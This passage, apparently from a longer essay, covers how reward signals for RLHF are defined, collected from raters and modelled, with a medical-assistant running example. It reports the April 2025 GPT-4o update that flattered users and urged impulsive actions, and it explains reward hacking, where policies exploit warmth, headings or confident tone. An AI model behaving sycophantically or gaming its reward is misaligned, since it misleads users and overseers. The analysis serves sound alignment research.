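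Four processes link the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization turns the definition into instruments, and application uses the instruments on data. In interrogation, researchers check whether the instruments and scores are valid, and they may revise the instruments or the definition as a result.

Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose which groups to consider, such as women and people with disabilities, and adopt a general definition that covers dehumanizing or offensive associations. This definition is still too vague to measure, so they list specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. After settling this definition, they decide who will do the counting, write instructions with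 examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies.

A written definition separates disputes about meaning from disputes about measurement. Someone with a disability might object that the list of demeaning patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational", and better counting wouldn't answer that objection. An audit might find that a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total, which has nothing to do with what "demeaning" means. Suppose a nurse complains that the medical assistant's reward model scores answers higher when they don't mention signs of bleeding. Without a written definition, the developer can't tell whether the raters overlooked something they were supposed to count or whether nobody intended them to count it. The nurse can also read and dispute a definition, which is much harder to do with a trained reward model.

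According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers usually go straight from the background concept to an instrument. For example, two popular tests of stereotyping in language models relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. The problem seems widespread. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks measured and how they scored it.

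### A definition of clinical usefulness

People could mean several things by a clinically useful answer: that it agrees with medical guidelines, that it covers every risk, that the patient can act on it, that it reassures the patient, or that the patient's health improves. Better health is what the developer ultimately wants, but nobody can see it in the text of an answer. Reassurance is easy to see, but it can be dangerous. Agreement with guidelines is checkable, but an answer can agree with every guideline and still leave the patient with no idea what to do. A reasonable choice is therefore:

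> An answer is clinically useful to the extent that it prepares an adult without medical training to choose a safe and effective next step, given the facts in their message.

The developer originally aimed for a sound decision, and this definition keeps that aim in a form that someone can judge by reading the answer. The definition needs to be broken into parts before anyone can apply it.

| Part | Weight | Counts for an answer | Counts against it |
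|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2 | Recommends a next step that current guidelines support | Recommends the wrong drug or dose, or refuses to advise when safe general advice exists |
| Safety | 2 | Names the risks that could change the decision and the symptoms that need urgent care | Gives false reassurance, or buries the relevant warning among generic ones |
| Fit | 1 | Uses the facts in the message and asks for any missing fact that would change the advice | Ignores a condition or medicine that the person mentioned |
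| Clarity | 1 | Lets a lay reader state the next step after one reading | Uses unexplained terms or hides the main advice |

Each part gets a score from 0 to 2, so the maximum total is 12. An error likely to cause serious harm sets the total to zero. Without that rule, an answer recommending a lethal dose could still earn 8 points for its warnings, fit and clarity.

Under this definition, a response gets no credit for its length, headings or warmth. Rewarding warmth is therefore an error, even if the warmth gets a frightened patient to call a doctor.

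Boundary cases show how to apply the definition where its wording leaves doubt. "Ask your pharmacist" gets no credit for advice if the man has said he takes warfarin, because that is enough information to warn him against ibuprofen. It gets full credit if he says he takes "some heart pills" and can't remember which. If he has already taken ibuprofen and his stools have turned black, the next step is urgent care, so an answer that compares painkillers scores zero even if every sentence in it is true. A pharmacist asking the same question falls outside the definition, which covers only people without medical training.

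The developer should also record what they chose to leave out of the definition. This one doesn't cover the price of the medicine, the comfort an answer gives, or the possibility that patients who rely on the assistant will see their doctors less often. Training may not account for these omissions, so the developer can use the list to decide what to monitor.

Suppose two answers both tell the man to buy acetaminophen instead of ibuprofen. Answer A does so in its first sentence, adds that black stools need urgent care, and stops. Answer B also warns that several days of acetaminophen can strengthen warfarin's effect and that sudden severe back pain can be a sign of internal bleeding, and it asks what else he takes. But it doesn't name the painkiller until the fifth paragraph and never explains the abbreviation "INR". Which answer is rated higher could depend on whether the definition gives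 safety twice the weight of clarity, as the one above does, or clarity twice the weight of safety.

| | Advice | Safety | Fit | Clarity | Total, safety counts double | Total, clarity counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | **10** |
| Answer B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **10** | 8 |

The two definitions list the same qualities but weight them differently, so a different answer comes out better under each. The argument for giving safety more weight is that a reader can tell when an answer is confusing and ask again, but can't tell when a warning is missing. Someone who thinks most confused readers give up would give clarity more weight.

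Real people disagree in much the same way. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians and five people who had received nutrition advice to write criteria for a chatbot's answers. For a question about Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, one dietitian wanted the answer to include a formula for daily fluid intake, while one lay participant wanted it to explain what the disease is. The dietitians generally drew on professional standards, while the lay participants cared more about plain language and layout. Language models also wrote criteria, but these mostly restated the question. One model's criteria required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a term that one dietitian wanted left out.

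### When the definition is a choice of values

Research could show how many confused readers ask again, but it couldn't settle other disagreements. Suppose the man replies that acetaminophen doesn't work for him, that he understands the bleeding risk, and that he's going to take ibuprofen anyway. Should a useful answer keep trying to dissuade him, or accept his decision and explain how to reduce the danger? Doctors who agree on all the medical facts could disagree about this because they give different weight to a patient's own choice.

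Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that can conflict. They think that researchers who proposed competing mathematical definitions of fairness disagreed about what fairness is, though they argued as if the definitions were rival measures of one thing. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such questions openly as questions of value, because the people a system affects are less able to join a debate conducted in mathematics.

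The choice also determines what counts as evidence of validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, give the example of hate speech, which could mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A classifier might measure the first well and the second badly, so no one can judge whether it is a valid measure of "hate speech" until someone picks a meaning.

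Developers using RLHF can't avoid this choice by leaving it to raters. If half the raters would respect the man's decision and half would keep warning him, the reward model learns some compromise that depends on whom the developer happened to hire. A written definition at least lets patients and doctors find out what the developer's values are, though those values may still be wrong.

### What published specifications settle

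The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is a definition of this kind on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that apply whatever a user or developer wants, and defaults, such as tone, that apply until someone asks for something else. The Spec also has a ranking of whose instructions take priority, and short examples of good and bad responses near difficult boundaries. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response provides the plan, and the bad one begins by raising ethical questions about the business.

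Some of the rules settle conflicts between qualities that everyone wants. For example, honesty can conflict with warmth, and under the Spec models should be polite but must not tell white lies. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model couldn't work all this out from an instruction to be "helpful and safe", because what that means depends on context and value judgments.

The Spec still leaves a lot to interpretation. It lists what an AI agent should consider before taking a risky action, such as whether the action is reversible and proportionate to the goal, but gives no formula for weighing them. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which needs case law because it can't cover every case. OpenAI also deliberately left out the details of how it trains the behavior. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the Spec is a partly systematized concept, and someone still has to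 build the instruments to measure it. For example, a rater can't work out from a general rule about truthfulness how much to mark down a medical answer that leaves out a sign of bleeding.

OpenAI keeps revising the text. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The August update clarified how models should respond to false premises and removed guidance written for older models.

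Writing a definition doesn't ensure that models follow it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% of the time. The improvement is real, although a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. These figures also don't isolate the effect of the written definition, because the newer models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

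### Criteria that people discover by grading

All of this assumes that people can describe what they want before they see any answers. The best evidence against that assumption is *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). In the study, nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and turns them into automatic checks. They graded outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

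Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. One noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags prohibited that. Two others first required everything extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most of it was.

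Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have helped, and compare the situation to courts, where new cases keep arriving and the standards never fully settle. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) later starts from the same premise. It presents a scoring tool that derives its criteria from the outputs, and criticizes earlier tools for expecting users to supply criteria in advance.

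The study was small, though, and it didn't test careful definitions. Seven of the nine participants began with criteria that a language model had suggested moments earlier, which would probably have changed once they saw real outputs. Nobody spent a day with colleagues working out boundary cases, so we can't learn from this study how much drift would remain after that kind of preparation.

The hashtag question exposed a gap in the rule, and filling that gap improves the definition. Political scientists improved their definition of democracy in a similar way. Many had defined it by free elections, but after noticing that some elected governments in Latin America had little authority over their militaries, they added that an elected government must have real power to govern. The proper noun rule, however, became weaker because the model kept breaking it. That would be a serious problem in RLHF.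 If the medical assistant stopped listing signs of bleeding, raters might get used to it and stop expecting the signs, and the definition would then allow the failure it was meant to catch.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether drift is refinement or overfitting, the machine learning term for fitting the examples seen so closely that the result doesn't generalize. Their full study had ten experts (the dietitians and five math teachers), ten lay users and five language models. Each wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then added to or revised them after reading three answers.

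There was evidence of both. One dietitian prohibited the paleo diet after an answer recommended it, which looks like refinement. But the three groups' criteria also became more alike, often because they described features of the answers everyone had just read. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording before seeing answers and an average of 4.2 afterwards. They wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions beforehand, but added or revised only 0.6 later. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether the later criteria produced better scores, and they leave open how much of the drift is genuine. A study could test this by having people revise their criteria on one set of answers and checking whether they still endorse the revisions on a fresh set.

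### Revising the definition on pilot answers

Developers can answer Shankar and colleagues by expecting revisions and controlling when they happen. Experts write version 1 of the definition from the questions alone, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend, then try it on pilot answers from several models. The developer keeps these answers out of training and testing. Each change needs a written reason based on the definition's purpose. A ruling on hashtags would be easy to justify, but changing "all" to "most" would require explaining why the exceptions are acceptable. Version 2 then stays fixed while raters produce the comparisons that train the reward model. This fits the original procedure, since Wallach and colleagues include pilot studies and expect practical problems to lead to changes in the definition.

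Each version should also come with a few fixed answers for people to rate again later. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and between the waves the researchers fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings. New AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but the rating of one unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44. After correcting for this drift, the researchers found no lasting gain, though the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Without the unchanged idea, they could have mistaken more generous ratings for better ideas.

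Under this reply, the definition no longer comes before all rating, only before the ratings used for training, and raters may still interpret it differently. The pilot answers also come from models not yet optimized against this reward, so they won't include the tricks that training will find. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed AI judge can come to agree less with its intended policy simply because the cases change. A definition that worked on the pilot answers may therefore need revising once training is under way, as may any rubric built from it. Each revision makes some of the old data suspect, because raters made those comparisons under a different definition. The developer then has to collect those comparisons again or train on a mixture of old and new ones.

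## Collecting human judgments that reflect the definition

A rating can fail to reflect the developer's definition even if the rater has read it. The rater may have no opinion about the answers, form one on the spot from whatever stands out, misunderstand the task, or take a word like "useful" to mean something else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for these problems before combining ratings, because each needs a different response.

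### Four faults in a rating

Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar case in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such a large swing, on content that gives people no reason for a preference, suggests a non-attitude. The developer should drop such ratings or give them less weight.

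Developers can also let raters decline to choose. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people comparing two answers could mark them as equally good, and did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. A form that required a choice would have recorded a preference in each of those 39 comparisons.

A constructed preference responds to the content, but the rater forms it during the task. One PRISM rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Someone might prefer a clear medical answer to a thorough one after reading a confusing answer, but prefer the thorough one after reading a dangerous answer. If scores change with wording, order or context, raters are probably constructing their preferences. Their ratings can still be useful, since a person who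 picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can learn from. Asking separately about advice, safety, fit and clarity should make the ratings more stable.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Raters didn't mention the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that their preferences were weak. Some may have forgotten the text or noticed the swap and said nothing, and Wu didn't ask them to choose again.

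Other faults come from the task itself. In PRISM, a chatbot sometimes repeated the user's message word for word, and one rater gave one such reply a 91 and another a 50. A high score for an obvious failure suggests that the rater was confused or wasn't reading. The developer should then fix the instructions or the interface, or screen out inattentive raters.

The last fault is measurement non-invariance, which means that a question doesn't measure the same thing for everyone who answers it. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they might disagree about an answer even if they want the same things from an assistant. This fault shows up as a stable pattern of disagreement between groups of raters. The remedy is a clearer instruction. Training a separate reward for each group would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

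### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

PRISM's 19.9% inconsistency rate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and responses, and in most of the others the rater may simply have liked one response better. But the average difference across all 683 pairs was 23.7 points. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by at least 58 on average, yet the 44 exact repeats the researchers examined closely differed by only 35. The typical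 rater was also inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. These numbers are hard to reconcile, and the true rate may be well above 19.9%.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. By the researchers' own coding, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings came from raters who correctly judged the more harmful prompt to be worse, by more than 15 points.

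The other three pairs are a better test, because the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But three pairs are too few to show how common such large differences are, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

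Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as faults of the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They based this classification partly on the type of content, so their finding that every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you was a non-attitude is close to true by definition.

### A consistent rater with a different meaning

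Repeating a question can't detect non-invariance. Someone who always takes "useful" to mean "reassuring" will give the same scores every time.

Developers can test for differential item functioning to find out whether groups of raters judge particular answers differently. In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning if two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. With raters, the developer adjusts for each group's overall harshness and checks which answers the groups still score differently.

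Suppose a developer hires nurses and customer-service workers to score medical answers out of 10. The nurses follow the definition. The customer-service workers have read it too, but they reward reassurance. Each rater would give the same scores a week later. The table shows each group's average scores.

| Answer | Nurses | Customer-service workers | Expected from customer-service workers | Actual minus expected |
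|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and clear | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong dose | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blunt, lists signs of bleeding | 8 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Warm, omits signs of bleeding | 4 | 6 | 3 | +3 |

The nurses' scores average 5.8 and the customer-service workers' average 4.8, so the customer-service workers are one point harsher overall. If that were the only difference, each of their scores would be one point below the nurses' score for the same answer. This holds for three answers. The other two differ from the expected score by three points in opposite directions, which suggests that the groups disagree about warmth and warnings. With real data, the developer would also need enough raters to rule out chance.

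This method shows that the groups differ but not which group is right. Here we can tell from the definition, because warnings earn credit under it and warmth does not. The method also needs enough answers on which the groups agree. If every answer had been blunt, the customer-service workers would have seemed four points harsher in general.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that rate text. It uses Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models from educational testing, to estimate how harsh each rater is. It then adds a term for how much harsher a rater is on a particular item than its overall harshness predicts. The largest disagreements with human raters suggested that the language models read severe rubric items more literally than people did but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

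### Errors that a confident tone hides

Comparing groups won't reveal a mistake that every rater makes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such mistakes among crowdworkers. One group checked responses for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while false statements and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. In Messick's terms, the overall scores under-represented accuracy.

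The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response written for a different prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less true. The workers still marked it as less factual.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

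| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so their ordering is uncertain. But the error rate they found in authoritative responses was 11 times the rate the crowdworkers found, compared with less than twice for cautious responses.

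A better definition probably wouldn't have fixed this, because the instructions already explained what a factual error was and asked workers to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. But the study also has evidence that definitions help. Workers' overall scores followed the listed errors more closely when they checked for those errors first than when they had no list.

Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its overall score, though they couldn't tell which caused the other. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues called this comparison preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

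Later work confirms that crowdworkers are unreliable at finding errors, and adds that they also report errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 of its crowdworkers' error markings and judged only 45.3% correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test.

As a partial remedy, Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained annotators and giving them incentives. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that bonuses for the best performers didn't improve accuracy when annotators corrected AI-suggested labels. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected. Bonuses might still help with fact-checking, a different task, but this result suggests choosing annotators who are skeptical of AI over paying for performance.

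### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can mislead a model's developer even when they report their preferences accurately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

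The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click measures whether someone liked a response at the time. This is often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like responses that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't publish a test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the clicks.

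OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of its pre-deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

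OpenAI had defined the goal beforehand in its Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but neither the added reward nor the release tests measured it. Asking the same users again wouldn't have helped, since people who like agreement will probably still like it a week later. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

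### Do errors average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues call validity "logically prior" to aggregation. In their view, developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The opposing view is that many unreliable ratings can still add up to a useful signal. If the errors are random, the mathematics supports this. Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer one answer if nobody made mistakes, and a random error reverses each choice with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected share of recorded choices for that answer is

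$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

If raters mistakenly choose the answer they like less 20% of the time, an answer preferred 75% of the time is chosen 65% of the time. The better-liked answer stays ahead as long as errors affect fewer than half the choices, and with enough ratings the developer can detect its lead.

Wu tested this by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a large dataset and training reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses.

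Wu considers this hidden damage, but the formula predicts a smaller gap. In the example above, the log-odds of the preference fall from 1.10 to 0.62 while the order of the answers stays the same. If all the gaps shrank by the same factor, a weaker KL penalty could make up for it. But the models trained on noisier labels relied more on length, and swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the clearest differences. Raters are probably most likely to make mistakes on those close pairs.

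Only some of the rating errors in the PluriHarms data cancel out when scores are averaged. For two equivalent questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave harm scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor requests, 24% gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the requests were equivalent, the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and adding more raters wouldn't have removed the shift.

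Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is biased toward leniency, because the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. But the gap could also mean that strict raters make fewer distinctions between prompts. The study measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. Someone who scored every prompt about self-harm at 95 would therefore count as very consistent, while someone who carefully distinguished mild prompts from serious ones might not.

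A rating error contributes to reward hacking if it correlates with a feature of the answer that the policy can produce. The person who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 added noise, but a policy can't exploit that noise because the greeting didn't change. The customer-service workers' error correlates with warmth. If they make up 60% of the raters and everyone votes for the answer their group scores higher, the reward model will learn to prefer the warm answer that omits the signs of bleeding. Adding raters from the same pool would only strengthen that preference. Non-attitudes can do similar harm if people with no opinion choose the more confident answer instead of choosing at random.

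The case for checking validity first is therefore strong for errors that raters share and weaker for random ones. The cheapest check, having raters score some items more than once, mostly finds random errors. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-rating project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would catch the person who scored the greeting three different ways, but they would miss both the customer-service workers and the crowdworkers who trusted a confident tone. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. For the medical assistant, it might be more useful to pay pharmacists to check a few hundred of the answers that ordinary raters liked best.

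## Turning judgments and criteria into a reward

Even reliable ratings have to be converted into a number that training can increase, and what that number leaves unmeasured depends on the method. A developer can train a single reward model on comparisons of whole answers, or train for separate scores on attributes such as truthfulness. Another option is to use a rubric, a weighted list of written criteria, and have a verifier (usually a language model) decide whether an answer meets each one.

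### One score from many comparisons

The reward models behind InstructGPT use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

The odds of A winning are therefore $e^{r_A-r_B}$. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B (odds of 3 to 1) and 60% prefer B to C (odds of 1.5 to 1). The score gaps are the logarithms of these odds, about 1.10 and 0.41. Adding them puts A about 1.5 above C, so the model predicts that 82% of raters would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two.

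That prediction can be badly wrong. For example, three equal groups of raters might care most about advice, safety and clarity respectively, and rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the developer can't tell from the scores that the raters disagree about what matters.

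Scores for different questions aren't comparable either. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own zero point (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be compared meaningfully only where similar training comparisons connect them. An answer about warfarin that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than an answer about a sprained ankle that scores 2, so a rule such as "only show patients answers that score above 2.5" would be arbitrary.

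### Features that always appear together

A more serious problem, because it can lead to reward hacking, is that comparisons can't separate a quality from something that always accompanies it. Suppose that in every training pair, one answer lists the signs of bleeding and has headings, while the other has neither. Let the score be $a$ points for listing the signs plus $b$ points for the headings. If 75% of raters prefer the answer with both, the data require only that $a + b = 1.10$. A reward model with $a = 1.10$ and $b = 0$ and one with $a = 0$ and $b = 1.10$ both fit perfectly.

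These two reward models agree on every training pair but disagree once the policy starts writing answers with headings and no warnings. The first model gives such an answer a 25% chance of beating a plain answer that lists the warnings, and the second gives it 75%. Collecting a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which model is right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar ambiguity in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

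Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the missing condition latent positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant features to have some chance of appearing in the data. A strong but imperfect correlation between features meets this condition, but the developer then needs far more data. The choice of raters can also create a misleading correlation. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained without information about who asked could learn to reward jargon for everyone.

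Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features and noisy preferences each made the errors worse, and that policies trained on the resulting rewards tended to score high on the learned reward but low on the true one.

A developer can break the link by editing answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds edited answers to the training data to separate the causes of quality from features that merely accompany it. In the example above, having raters compare a plain answer with warnings to a formatted answer without them would reveal $a - b$. A definition helps the developer choose which features to vary, since under it warnings count towards clinical usefulness and headings don't. But developers can only make these edits for features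 they have thought of.

Editing also doesn't reveal how carefully people read. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true gap in quality multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default tendency to choose one of the answers. Suppose 60% of raters choose A, which is a log-odds of 0.41. A could be better by 0.41, with raters fully attentive. It could also be worse by a full point, with raters half attentive and a habit of choosing the longer answer adding 0.91. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model would show which is right. The developer needs an assumption about raters' habits or a different kind of evidence, such as a pharmacist's careful check of the same pairs.

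Predicting raters' choices more accurately doesn't necessarily make a reward model better. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra pieces of information about each response: its length, toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between assistant responses, this raised a measure of ranking accuracy from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that gain may just reflect raters' bias towards length.

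### Separate scores for named attributes

A single reward score doesn't show whether a response did well because of its warnings or its headings. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to show this with ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response 19 labeled scores, including correctness, honesty and verbosity. They trained these scores on absolute ratings because comparisons discard information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Some of the 19 scores overlap. For example, there are two for helpfulness because human annotators rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another under different instructions.

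A second network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and a small one for a math problem. The network learns to set these weights from ordinary comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, so the same identification problem applies. If two attributes always rise together in those comparisons, the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them.

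Most of the scores also correlated strongly with verbosity. ArmoRM's developers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the correlation was zero on a reference dataset. This removes a known source of irrelevant variance, but the correlation may not stay at zero once training changes the responses. The subtraction can also penalize a medical answer that is longer because it contains a necessary warning.

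Naming the attributes didn't reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from. But the design leaves out any quality without its own score. None of the 19 scores measures whether an answer fits the patient's other medicines, and the safety score comes from true-or-false judgments of whether a response is safe, not from whether it names the symptoms that need urgent care.

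The labels may also mislead. In a forum post, one researcher reports measuring how often each score was higher for the response people had preferred. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, where people chose the more helpful or less harmful response, only one of the 19 scores reached the 65% accuracy needed to pass. On two more structured datasets, 17 and 18 passed. The verbosity score was right 39% of the time on HH-RLHF, but 95% of the time on pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. The author concludes that labels are necessary but not sufficient for auditing a reward, because whether a score matches its label depends on the test data as well as the model.

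That conclusion is sensible, but the audit is weaker than it looks. The post says that only one score beat chance on HH-RLHF, but a second score was right on 60% of the 800 pairs, far more than guessing would produce. The audit may also have mislabeled some scores. It reports scores for engagement, relevance and depth, which aren't among the 19 that ArmoRM's developers list. The only score to pass on HH-RLHF was "readability", and the readability score on the developers' list comes from ratings of code. Verbosity is on both lists, but ArmoRM learned it from an earlier version of the dataset that supplied the targeted pairs, so that test was a favorable one.

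Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a related problem inside ArmoRM, whose output can be written as a sum of contributions from the parts of each layer. Nadaf swapped each part's activity between preferred and rejected responses and measured how much the output changed. These changes had almost no correlation with the contributions (−0.03). The result suggests that the largest term in a sum may not be the one that matters most, though Nadaf tested parts of the network rather than the 19 attributes.

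### Rubrics and compensation

A rubric makes both the criteria and their weights readable. The usual reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Many rubrics also subtract points for listed faults.

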